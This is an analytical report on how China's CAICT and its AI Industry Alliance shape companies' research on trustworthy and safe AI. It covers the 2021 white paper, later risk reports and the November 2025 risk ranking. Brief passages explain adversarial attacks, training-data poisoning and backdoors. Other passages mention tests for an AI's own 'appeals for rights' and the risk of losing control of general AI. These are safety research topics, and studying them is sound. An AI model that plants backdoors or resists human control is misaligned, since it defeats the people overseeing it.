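# How CAICT and China's AI Industry Alliance shape corporate research on trustworthy and safe AI

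## What CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance are

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute that works for China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It advises the government, helps draft policy documents and tests equipment and software. Since 2018 it has also evaluated AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a Chinese industry body in which CAICT has a leading role. CAICT and the AIIA have published papers on AI risks and run safety tests on models, and in December 2024 they recruited 17 companies to a voluntary pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. Neither body has the legal power to compel companies. Their influence on Chinese companies' safety research depends partly on who backs them and on which other authorities a company has to obey.

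### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT dates from 1957 and was a telecoms institute for most of its history. According to *Profile* (2018), by the Washington think tank New America, people in the industry still sometimes used its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. On the website of GSA, a trade body for mobile-network suppliers, CAICT describes itself as a "specialized think-tank for the government" and a platform for the industry's development, so it serves both the industry and the government that regulates it.

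In its July 2021 service catalogue, 中国信通院's *产品服务导册* (2021), CAICT claimed a leading part in supporting the drafting of 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents since 2013. Nine of the 17 were State Council documents, and eight came from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Of the 112 ministry-level documents, 49 were issued jointly by several ministries. "Supporting" a draft can mean writing the text or supplying figures for it, and CAICT drew up the list to impress customers, so the list is better evidence of access than of authorship. Still, few research institutes anywhere could claim as much access, and MIIT does leave much of its drafting and standards work to CAICT.

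CAICT is a public institution directly under the ministry. Such bodies belong to the state but stand outside the civil service, and they can be funded by the state budget, by fees, or by both. It is unclear how much of CAICT's income comes from each source and how many people it employs. CAICT's catalogue offers testing, certification and consulting to both firms and governments, so a company whose model CAICT grades may also be its customer. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study that looked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes commercial incentives as probably an important reason for companies to take part in such evaluations, because they can show their scores to potential buyers. CAICT also manages an AI evaluation laboratory that has MIIT key laboratory status.

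CAICT cannot compel anyone on its own authority, but New America called it "more than a brain trust, with significant regulatory roles". It tests products and helps write the requirements for the telecoms equipment certification system run by MIIT, which gives it real power over manufacturers. That power comes from the ministry and does not automatically extend to AI models, which companies submit to CAICT's safety tests by choice.

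Yu Xiaohui, who led CAICT as president and deputy party secretary through most of its recent work on AI, has left to become vice-minister of MIIT. The human resources ministry announced his appointment by the State Council, China's cabinet, on 20 September 2026, according to *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (央广网, 2026), a notice on China National Radio's website. Three days later he opened a telecoms exhibition in his new post and called for closer integration of AI with communications networks, the news agency Xinhua reported in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (周, 2026). It is less clear who runs CAICT now. On 24 November 2026 the business news service Yicai still gave Wang Zhiqin, a senior figure in China's 6G programme, the title of vice-president in *中国信通院王志勤：6G将与AI双向赋能* (第一财经, 2026). For companies, Yu's promotion may matter more than who succeeds him, because someone who knows CAICT's AI programme from the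 inside now helps to run a ministry that can issue binding rules.

### The alliance

The AIIA began in October 2017 under the guidance of four central bodies: MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online content and generative AI. China has many industry alliances, which *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes as platforms where local governments, universities and companies work together. The AIIA's membership extends well beyond the developers of large models. In June 2026 the AIIA began preparing a working group on token services (tokens are the units of text that language models process). According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national engineering centre for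 industrial control security, 22 organisations joined CAICT in the preparations, including Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three state telecoms operators.

Accounts of the alliance's tie to CAICT vary. Some describe it as part of CAICT, others as a partner of CAICT or a body under MIIT's guidance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that CAICT "manages" the alliance, and evidence from the two bodies themselves supports this. Wang Yuntao's *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a presentation on China's AI policies for an international telecoms audience, names both organisations on its title slide and gives a CAICT e-mail address. Hu Naying's biography in AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu* says that she holds a post in the safety and governance department of CAICT's AI institute and heads the governance group of the alliance's committee on safety and governance. CAICT also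 led the token group. But the alliance does deal with outsiders under its own name. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum with GSMA, the association of mobile operators. The AIIA seems to be a separate membership body whose day-to-day work is done largely by CAICT staff.

MIIT ranks above both CAICT and the alliance. Guests at the alliance's 16th plenary meeting, in Beijing on 3 February 2026, included a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department and Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of MIIT, chairs the alliance's strategic committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports these details in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Two months later, more than 300 people attended the 17th plenary in Wuhan, where another deputy head of the same department gave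 the keynote. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that he put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies, and set out five priorities, with manufacturing as the main battlefield and application as the key driver. Companies that look to the alliance for signs of what the ministry wants will hear a great deal about deployment, which competes with safety for their attention.

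CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Luong and Arnold's study, wrote in its 2021 summary that the state in some cases uses the AIIA to "pick winners", meaning companies that then receive government subsidies. This finding concerns industrial policy and does not link subsidies to safety work. But it gives members a reason, apart from any legal one, to stay in good standing with the alliance, and signing a safety pledge is one easy way to do so.

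### Who can compel a company

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public deals with several authorities, and CAICT is among the weaker ones. CAC and MIIT can both compel the company. MIIT also sets industrial policy and must clear apps before app stores may carry them. In April 2026, CAC, MIIT and three other bodies published interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, which take effect on 15 July. A weekly digest reported the same week that ten departments, including MIIT, had issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI.

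CAICT belongs to MIIT, while CAC leads on generative AI. An idea from a CAICT paper can therefore get into an MIIT document more easily than into the CAC rules that chatbot developers worry about most.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provides the technical detail. It also drafts China's main AI safety standards and now has a working group on AI safety. Its documents are mostly voluntary. For example, the AI Safety Governance Framework it released in September 2024 gives advice on managing risk. A standard gains force through a regulator's authority, when the regulator uses it to judge whether a service complies.

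The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), by contrast, is oriented towards foreign governments and institutes. It is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members that appeared on its website shortly before its launch in February 2025, including CAICT, Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under MIIT. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, was listed as a speaker at the launch in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese-language documents, concludes that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. It describes CnAISDA's tie to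 the government as ambiguous and reports few signs that the association would test models at home, as the British and American institutes do. It also finds that CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua, which supplies its address and telephone number. CAICT therefore tests Chinese models in its own right, and its membership of CnAISDA gives it no additional authority over their developers.

### What *anquan* means

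Much of the disagreement about how much "AI safety" work these bodies do starts with the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It is part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and Chinese speakers also use it for AI safety as discussed at the international summits. DigiChina points out that the word is also politically important, since balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's central themes.

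Translators differ on whether to render the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety" or "security". TC260 and CSET give slightly different English titles to TC260's document on basic requirements for generative AI services. CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its English name puts safety first and calls it an association. The AIIA's committee on the subject uses both "security" and "safety" in its English name, "Security&Safety Governance Committee". Some researchers write "safety/security" throughout.

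How *anquan* is translated affects what one counts as AI safety work. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. DigiChina treats it as a framework for AI security, part of a Chinese line of policy thinking with its own history. A reader who finds "AI safety framework, 2018" in an English list could take it for an early document about the loss of human control over AI. The same ambiguity affects CAICT's tests. Under the heading of *anquan*, CAICT has tested model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and also for what it labels "appeals for rights" by the AI itself. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* tentatively connects the last of these with fears of losing control. A company can do a great deal of *anquan* research, in good faith and with CAICT's approval, that consists mostly of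 keeping forbidden content out of its chatbot's answers.

### Influence without legal power

CAICT and the AIIA can still affect what companies study by naming problems, measuring them, collecting pledges, and feeding their ideas into standards and rules. Each method would leave a different kind of evidence, and each kind can be misread in a different way.

CAICT's oldest method of influence is naming the qualities and risks of AI. Its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI gave companies a vocabulary for AI that is reliable, explainable, protective of data, accountable and fair, and later CAICT reports have added further risks. If this method worked, company papers and safety teams should have taken up CAICT's categories only after it published them. "Fairness" and "explainability" were common terms in English-language research, so their appearance in a Chinese company's paper is weak evidence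 of CAICT's influence. A citation of the CAICT document, or a category peculiar to CAICT, would be stronger evidence. Companies that belong to the alliance can also contribute to its documents, so a risk may appear in one because a member was already working on it.

CAICT began its AI Safety Benchmark, a programme of safety tests for AI models, in 2024. If the benchmark steers research, models should improve from round to round on the risks it tests, and developers should publish work on the failures it exposed. Progress on tested risks should be compared with progress on untested ones, since a general improvement could simply come from better models. Even a clear gain on the tested risks is ambiguous, because a developer may get the same score by studying why a model misbehaves or by adding a filter for the kinds of question CAICT asks.

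Judging the pledge's effect requires comparing what signatories disclosed before and after December 2024, and checking whether companies that did not sign made similar disclosures. Companies that already had safety teams were presumably the most willing to sign, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, had already signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) in May 2024, so its later safety work cannot be credited to the Chinese pledge without some way of separating the effects of the two.

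Of the four routes, only standards and rules can become binding on companies, and CAC or MIIT would be the one to impose them. The alliance has access to the early stages. According to SESEC, it works on AI standards with MIIT/TC01, the ministry's own technical committee, and with TC602 of the China Communications Standards Association. Signs of influence would include wording that moves from an alliance document into a standard and then into a regulation, or CAICT's name in lists of drafters. These would be strong evidence of influence on the rules but weaker evidence of influence on research, because a company may be able to satisfy a rule by testing outputs and blocking some of them, without having to learn anything new about how its models behave.

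## The 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI

CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the fullest early statement of what CAICT means by trustworthy AI. JD Explore Academy was a research arm of JD, one of China's largest e-commerce companies. CSET (2023) dates the paper to 9 July 2021, and CAICT released it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when public worries about AI concerned face recognition, driver-assistance software and recommendation algorithms. Because a company co-wrote the paper, it is useful for examining whether CAICT gave companies an agenda or took one from them.

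The preface opens by quoting Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI had to be secure, reliable and controllable, and by citing the AI principles that the G20 governments adopted in June 2019. CAICT and JD then argue that companies must put such principles into practice soon.

The 2021 white paper defines trustworthy AI as a complete methodology, from industry's perspective, for putting the requirements of AI governance into effect. CAICT repeated the definition in its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022). The methodology is meant as a "bridge" between governance and industrial practice. By this definition, trustworthiness is mostly a matter of what a company does and only partly a property of its models. Much of this work, such as keeping logs, appointing a review committee and checking where data came from, requires no research.

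### Five characteristics and the risks behind them

The white paper's framework has five "characteristics of trustworthiness": reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. Matt Sheehan translated the framework in *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), an analysis for the American think tank MacroPolo.

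For each characteristic, the white paper sets tasks for developers at three stages: planning and design, development and testing, and operation. CAICT still used this grid two years later, when Wang (2023) presented it to an international audience in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*. The table below lists a selection of tasks from his version. Three of the risks come from China Daily's report on the launch, *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021). The risks listed for data protection and clear responsibility are inferred from the characteristics themselves.

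| Characteristic | Risk | Examples of the developer's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Insecure algorithms cause harm in use | Let a human take over; test security, robustness and reproducibility; monitor the running system |
| Transparent and explainable | Nobody can see how the model decides | Assess how interpretable the model is; explain its functions and purpose; label the system as AI |
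| Data protection | Personal data leak or companies misuse them | Assess data risks; review the legality of collection, use and storage |
| Clear responsibility | Nobody knows who is liable for an accident | Assign duties and user rights at the design stage; keep logs; set up compensation |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Bias in the data produces biased decisions | Collect comprehensive samples; test for fairness; open channels for feedback |

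CAICT supplied cases for most of these risks. Wang's slides include a report that the Chinese company RealAI had unlocked 19 mobile phones with glasses made to fool their face recognition. The 2022 white paper illustrates liability with a British patient who died after robotic surgery in 2015, and privacy with Chinese shops that a television programme had caught collecting customers' face data.

Under "controllable", the white paper calls for designing a system so that a person can take over, as a driver takes back the wheel. This is ordinary safety engineering. It does not address the concern that a very capable AI might resist being switched off, though a present-day reader might assume it does.

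A competent engineer or lawyer could have used 2021 methods to do most of the work the grid requires. Research was needed where those methods were weak, and CAICT and JD dealt with those areas in the technical part.

### The technical part: four problems

The technical part covers stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. The preface describes stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns of all parties. CAICT returned to the subject in April 2022, citing the 2021 paper for the same four technologies and summarising the research on each. Much of the detail below comes from that summary.

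**Stability** is a system's ability to withstand deliberate interference. In an adversarial attack, the attacker adds a small disturbance δ to an input x so that the model f gives a different answer, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), although a person would notice little or nothing. A sticker on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a speed limit. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and a backdoor makes an otherwise normal model misbehave when a hidden trigger is present. A standard defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, in which developers search for the most damaging δ within a set size and train the model to answer correctly despite it. CAICT observed that work on stability was gradually widening from digital files to physical objects such as road signs, and that testing techniques had become key. It named Huawei and Baidu as companies that had already released such techniques.

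**Explainability** means that people can understand why a system made a given decision. CAICT listed several ways to achieve it and judged all of them to be at an early stage. Researchers can make a model's intermediate states visible, or work out which features of the input drove a prediction. Influence functions estimate how much each training example shaped the finished model. Another method fits a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to a single decision. This can explain why one applicant was refused a loan, for example, but the explanation may not hold for the next applicant.

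The 2021 paper is most specific about method in its discussion of privacy protection. According to CSET's summary, CAICT and JD recommended more use of federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to several participants, such as hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which never leave the hospital, and sends back only the changed parameters. The server averages these before the next round.

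Differential privacy adds random noise, so that the result barely depends on any one person. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means an observer learns almost nothing about whether a given person's record was in the data. The noise reduces accuracy, and how to limit that loss is a research question.

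CSET's summary describes both methods as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. That fits differential privacy fairly well, since limiting the influence of one record also limits what one poisoned record can do. It fits federated learning less well, because the server cannot inspect participants' training data, so a dishonest participant can send back a corrupted update.

CAICT's white paper describes **fairness** as the equal treatment of users. It traces unfair decisions mainly to data that give some groups too little weight, and it recommends that developers build more varied datasets, recheck them periodically and use algorithms with a measurable standard of fairness. It does not specify the standard, and common ones can conflict. One requires a model to approve the same share of each group, and another requires the same error rates in each group. When the groups differ in the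 quantity the model predicts, a useful model generally cannot meet both.

All four were established topics in machine learning. The white paper would have confirmed the choice of subject for a university group or company laboratory already working on adversarial examples, without changing its direction.

### Demands on companies and the industry

CAICT and JD asked companies to build trustworthiness into their corporate culture, their management and every stage of a system's life, from design to operation. They asked the industry as a whole for a system of standards and third-party assessment. CSET's summary also lists recommendations for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI and for commercial AI insurance. Insurers have to price the risk of harm from an AI system, so such insurance could reward developers who can show good test results.

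Sheehan considered the emphasis on testing one of the most promising parts of the paper. He compared it with ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that spurred progress in computer vision by measuring it, and suggested that benchmarks for explainability or robustness could spur progress in those areas too. He expected the early tests to be crude.

Testing began before the white paper. The AIIA issued a guide to trustworthy AI practice in 2020 and published a first round of assessments, which covered 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. In April 2021 CAICT invited companies to submit products to its own Trustworthy AI Evaluation. Three months later it co-wrote the white paper, which recommended testing and assessment. CAICT offers testing as a service, so it had an interest in making that recommendation, though that does not make the recommendation wrong.

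The 2021 white paper is good evidence of what CAICT and JD considered important, or wanted others to think they did, but not that any laboratory changed its plans in response. The 2022 white paper goes a little further and calls companies the main force in practising trustworthy AI. Its examples are the AI principles that Google, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii, among others, had adopted since 2018, and software tools from IBM, Microsoft, Huawei and JD. At least some of this work predates the July 2021 white paper, and the American companies had no reason to follow a Chinese ministry's think tank.

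Wang was less upbeat in his 2023 slides, where he wrote that "empty talk" of trustworthy AI is not enough. He cited scholars who accuse companies of shelving their AI principles and issuing ethics documents as "moral whitewashing", and noted that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. This criticism, made twenty months after the white paper, is stronger evidence than the 2022 paper's praise because it came from CAICT itself, which had an incentive to present its framework as a success.

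Officials were still interested in the paper after its technical content had become dated. In July 2025, four years to the day after publication, China's contact point at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, entered it in the organisation's database of AI policies as *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025). The entry records the paper's objectives, but the listing does not make the paper binding.

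### Caution about general AI

The paper's policy recommendations, as listed by CSET, include legislation, insurance and "a cautious approach" to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The advice on AGI is the most unusual, because few government-linked bodies anywhere were advising on it in 2021.

In 2021 CAICT treated general AI as a reason for caution, but its 2018 white paper on AI security had treated it as a goal of safety cooperation. The 2018 paper, parts of which appeared in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), proposed international research on the weak points of deep learning, partly to "promote a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence".

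A similar change appeared in Chinese academic writing. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AGI arrived. They attributed these risks to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to a machine's autonomous consciousness, which people might be unable to control. They proposed assessing an AGI by its capabilities, motives and behaviour, and restricting its basic values during development. These proposals resemble what researchers abroad call alignment.

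None of the five characteristics or four technical problems in the white paper's framework gives a company a task concerning AGI, so a developer could have followed the whole framework and ignored the warning. CAICT's tone had also changed by April 2022, when it described models trained on text, images and sound together as a useful exploration of the way to more general AI, in a passage that contains no warning.

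### What changed between 2018 and 2022

The 2018 paper had a wider scope and a different focus. CAICT sorted the risks of AI into six kinds: cybersecurity, data security, algorithmic security, information security, societal security and national security. Societal security included mass unemployment, and national security included military uses of AI and the safety of the political system. The paper also covered the use of AI for security, with sections on censorship, monitoring public opinion and network defence.

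The white paper's research agenda reflected worry about dependence on foreign technology. CAICT called China's AI industry an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations, and urged domestic work on chips, sensors and basic algorithms to escape a foreign "stranglehold". It also said that research on AI security lagged behind research on applications, and asked research institutes, AI companies and cybersecurity companies to study attack and defence, build platforms for practising both, and develop shared libraries of test samples.

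The 2021 paper kept the technical concerns raised in 2018. Its five characteristics cover opaque algorithms, biased training data, privacy leaks and weak robustness, but leave out unemployment, military risk, AI for censorship and foreign dependence. An engineer or a customer abroad could recognise the remaining concerns, which were organised around the life of a product. The change made the agenda narrower but easier for companies to use.

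The 2022 paper, a broad survey of the industry, made trustworthiness one of three directions of development, alongside technical innovation and engineering practice. Its passages on trustworthiness repeat the 2021 paper's definition and four technologies, with several additions.

The largest addition in the 2022 paper is a proposal for grading AI systems. CAICT divided systems by autonomy into those that assist people, those that mix human and machine decisions, and those that act entirely on their own. It then divided each class by importance and possible harm into medium-to-low, high and very high risk, making nine categories. CAICT explained that laws and drafts in Europe, North America and China had called for grading without offering a usable method. The paper also included a safety framework CAICT drew up in December 2020, under which companies should start with safety goals and then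 work down to capabilities, technology and management.

CAICT also discussed two difficulties for researchers. Stability, fairness and explainability can support or hinder one another, so work on one alone may damage the others. A trustworthy algorithm can also run on an insecure operating system, software framework or chip, so research has to cover those layers too. This research agenda is the most demanding in the three papers and takes up about a page. CAICT's later reports, including the 2025 safety governance report that ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* introduces to English readers, turned to large language models and a longer list of risks.

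### JD's survey and the direction of influence

In October 2021, three months after the white paper, researchers at JD posted *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a long academic survey meant to guide people who build AI systems. The survey organises the field's scattered methods by stage, from data collection through development and deployment to continuous monitoring and governance, and proposes actions for each stage. The white paper has a similar plan and the same aim of turning principles into practice.

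The two lists of problems overlap heavily. The company's survey has eight: robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy preservation and accountability. Six of them correspond to the white paper's characteristics, though the white paper puts explainability and transparency under one heading. Reproducibility is a test within the white paper's grid. Generalisation, a model's ability to do well on data unlike its training data, has no heading of its own in the grid, although it determines whether a model works outside the laboratory. The white paper, which CAICT co-wrote, lists "controllable", a word from Xi's 2018 speech, as a characteristic, but the survey has no such heading.

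The order of publication proves little, because a survey of that length takes months to prepare and the JD researchers had probably begun it before the white paper came out. Tao Dacheng, who headed JD Explore Academy at the time, did not co-write the survey, and JD may have had two groups working on the subject largely independently.

CAICT provides better evidence that the company contributed ideas. In his 2023 slides, Wang describes stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness as the "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness, and credits them to a talk that Tao gave at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. By CAICT's own account, then, a JD scientist formulated the technical core of its framework. This does not show that Tao invented the list. Sheehan found that the five characteristics almost exactly matched a framework that the consulting firm Deloitte had published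 the year before, and were close to the OECD's definition. Wang himself traced such elements to a review of 84 ethics documents from around the world. Most plausibly, both partners drew on an international vocabulary, with JD supplying the technical detail and CAICT the standards and assessments.

The JD researchers ended by calling for a shift to AI systems that are trustworthy in every respect at once. In April 2022, CAICT made a similar argument about combining the requirements. CAICT may have taken the point from JD, but many researchers were making it by then.

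After its white paper with JD, CAICT wrote a follow-up on trustworthy AI with Tsinghua University and Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba. The follow-up's outline, which BestHub reposted, keeps robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy and adds chapters on generative models and on tools for detecting faults. The follow-up reflected Ant's own line of work, as the earlier paper had reflected JD's.

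Bowen Zhou, the last author of the JD survey, later moved to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he co-authored *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). This position paper offers a roadmap to "trustworthy AGI" and deals with systems that might do harm through their own autonomy. The phrase "trustworthy AI" has also stayed in official use. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) applies it to the ethics-review measures of April 2026.

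## CAICT's risk reports since 2023 and how they rank research priorities

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, attention shifted from the applications covered in CAICT's earlier papers to large language models. CAICT has published long reports on AI risk every year since 2023. Since 2024 it has also told companies how to prioritize risks, and its November 2025 ranking is the closest it has come to publishing research priorities.

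### Two reports in 2023

CAICT's Institute of Policy and Economics and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Key Laboratory of Intelligent Algorithm Security jointly issued a report on governing large models in November 2023 (CAICT and Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023).

In December another part of CAICT, its cloud computing and big data institute, wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on trustworthy large models, with SenseTime, a Chinese company known for face recognition. The report lists five kinds of risk: security holes, privacy leaks, weakness against attack, bias, and infringement and misuse. Most of these fit the characteristics in the 2021 white paper. Misuse fits badly because the 2021 framework dealt mainly with systems that fail their users, and a model that writes a convincing e-mail for a fraudster is doing what its user wants.

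SenseTime and CAICT began work in September 2023 and interviewed developers of large models and companies that build services on them. Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu contributed, so the list of risks may partly reflect their existing work. SenseTime also had a product to sell, a toolkit for governing generative AI called SenseTrust, which CAICT cited a year later as an example of good company practice.

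### The 2024 report: risks inside and outside the system

CAICT wrote *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), its AI risk governance report of December 2024, for companies that develop or deploy AI. It sorts risks by where they arise. "Endogenous" risks come from the system itself: poisoned or badly labelled training data, models that nobody can explain or that attackers can fool or steal, and flaws in software and computing infrastructure. "Derivative" risks come from use, and CAICT arranged them by who suffers:

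- Individuals and organisations face leaks, legal trouble and fraud. CAICT's example is a deepfake scam in Hong Kong that cost the victim 200 million Hong Kong dollars.
- States and societies face disinformation and the loss of jobs.
- Humanity as a whole faces rising energy use and the misuse of AI for nuclear and biochemical weapons.

Loss of control is a minor part of this scheme. CAICT mentions it as an operational fault, and otherwise mainly when summarising international declarations and foreign scientists' warnings.

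CAICT advised developers to clean and label training data and to use privacy-preserving computation during training. In testing, they should add guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, and fine-tune the model to strengthen its defences. After deployment, they should have outsiders run safety benchmarks. CAICT also recommended red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, together with a "blue team" that defends it. As with most of the 2021 tasks, developers could do nearly all of this with existing methods. The main exception was explaining how a model reaches its decisions, which still needed basic research and which CAICT covered in part of one sentence.

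The 2024 report also contains a method for setting priorities. CAICT argued that removing every risk is neither worthwhile nor technically possible, so a company has to choose which risks to address. The company first estimates the severity of each risk from its potential harm and likelihood. It then compares the severity with how much risk is acceptable, which depends on the company's technology and resources, the setting, the law and social ethics. The priority is high if severity far exceeds the acceptable level, medium if the two are about equal, and low if severity is far below it.

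CAICT advises a company to delay or cancel deployment if it cannot soon reduce a high-priority risk with a large effect. The company can accept low-priority risks while monitoring them, and insure against those that would cost a lot of money but do little social harm. Advice to cancel a deployment is strong, but each company decides which risks are acceptable, and one that wants to launch a product has a reason to be lenient.

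### How CAICT ranked risks in November 2025

On 24 November 2025 CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety, whose title is easily confused with that of the blue book that followed in January 2026. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, CAICT rates each risk on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and "technological maturity", and uses the ratings to decide which governance measures should come first.

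| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already present | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control of future general AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or with limited reach | Not rated separately | Not rated separately | Not rated separately | Low |

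A data leak does limited damage, but companies already use chatbots widely and leaks are likely, so two high ratings raise its priority to medium. Loss of control has the worst possible outcome in the table, but two low ratings reduce its priority to medium-low. CAICT gave no example of a high-priority risk. It added that loss of control calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

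Maturity is the least clear of the three variables. It could refer to the technology that creates a risk or to the technology that would prevent it. CAICT's examples suggest the first, since chatbots exist, general AI does not, and proof-of-concept uses rank low. If so, maturity overlaps with likelihood, because a technology that does not yet exist cannot yet do harm, and the method marks down distant risks twice.

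On the other reading, a research director would reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If nobody can reliably control a highly capable system, that is a reason to start research on control now, because it may take years. Regulators can reasonably rank this risk below data leaks, which a rule issued this year could reduce, while a company might put it first in its research budget. CAICT's call for technical preparation suggests that it saw this difference, but its ranking has no separate column for research priority.

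The ranking depends heavily on the choice of variables. Under the 2024 method, a company weighed a risk's severity against what it could accept, so a catastrophe that no one can accept might have ranked as a high priority even at a low probability. In 2025 CAICT replaced acceptability with maturity, and the risk of catastrophe from general AI ranked below that of chatbots leaking information.

### A worked example: help with biological weapons

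CAICT has not published a rating under this method for AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. The rating here, including its numbers, is the author's illustration. It multiplies a severity score from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) by likelihood and maturity scores, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

Biochemical misuse gets a 4 for severity because CAICT counted it among the threats to all humanity in 2024. Likelihood is harder to score. An assessor who looks for past attacks would probably give it a 1, while one who looks at whether the obstacles to an attack are falling might give it a 2. The second assessor could cite Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, who warned in an essay summarised by AI Safety in China that models stripped of their safety features can make it technically easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. Maturity depends on the technology being assessed.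 Chatbots that answer biology questions are mature, but a system that could guide a beginner through the whole process would be much less so.

| Risk and assumptions | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot data leaks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Loss of control of general AI | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Biological weapons: attack unlikely, technology immature | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Biological weapons: attack unlikely, technology mature | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
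| Biological weapons: attack fairly likely, technology mature | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The scores rank the two risks that CAICT did rate in the same order as CAICT. The score for biological weapons ranges from 4, the same as loss of control, to 24, far above data leaks, depending only on how the assessor interprets two words.

The severity scale also involves a judgement, since scoring from 1 to 4 treats a catastrophe as four times as bad as a data leak. If it were a million times as bad, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would outweigh a certain leak by a factor of a thousand, and loss of control would top the list. CAICT could fairly reply that both figures are guesses, and that multiplying an enormous guess by a tiny one will always favour the most speculative danger. That is a respectable reason to discount remote risks, but it is still a choice about how to treat uncertainty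 that the three ratings do not determine.

Other Chinese researchers have tried to base their grades more closely on evidence. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI tools and human experts break down real incidents into standard "risk label cards". They then graded the risks of language models as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a software security scheme that scores factors such as how much damage an attack does and how easily others can repeat it. Anyone can check these grades against the incidents. But the method helps little with dangers that have not yet caused any incidents, and CAICT's method also depends most on opinion when grading those dangers.

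### The missing weapons risks

CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse in the November 2025 report, even though Yu Xiaohui, then its president, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks in July. AI Safety in China called the omission surprising. Three days after CAICT released the report, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".

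CAICT has not publicly explained the omission. It is probably not a policy, since CAICT had named nuclear and biochemical misuse in December 2024 and returned to the subject in January 2026. It may reflect which risks CAICT had test results for. The November report contains the first full results of its tests on coding models, and cyberattacks received far more attention than any other kind of misuse. A company using the report to plan its safety research would have found good reason to study malicious code, but no mention of pathogens.

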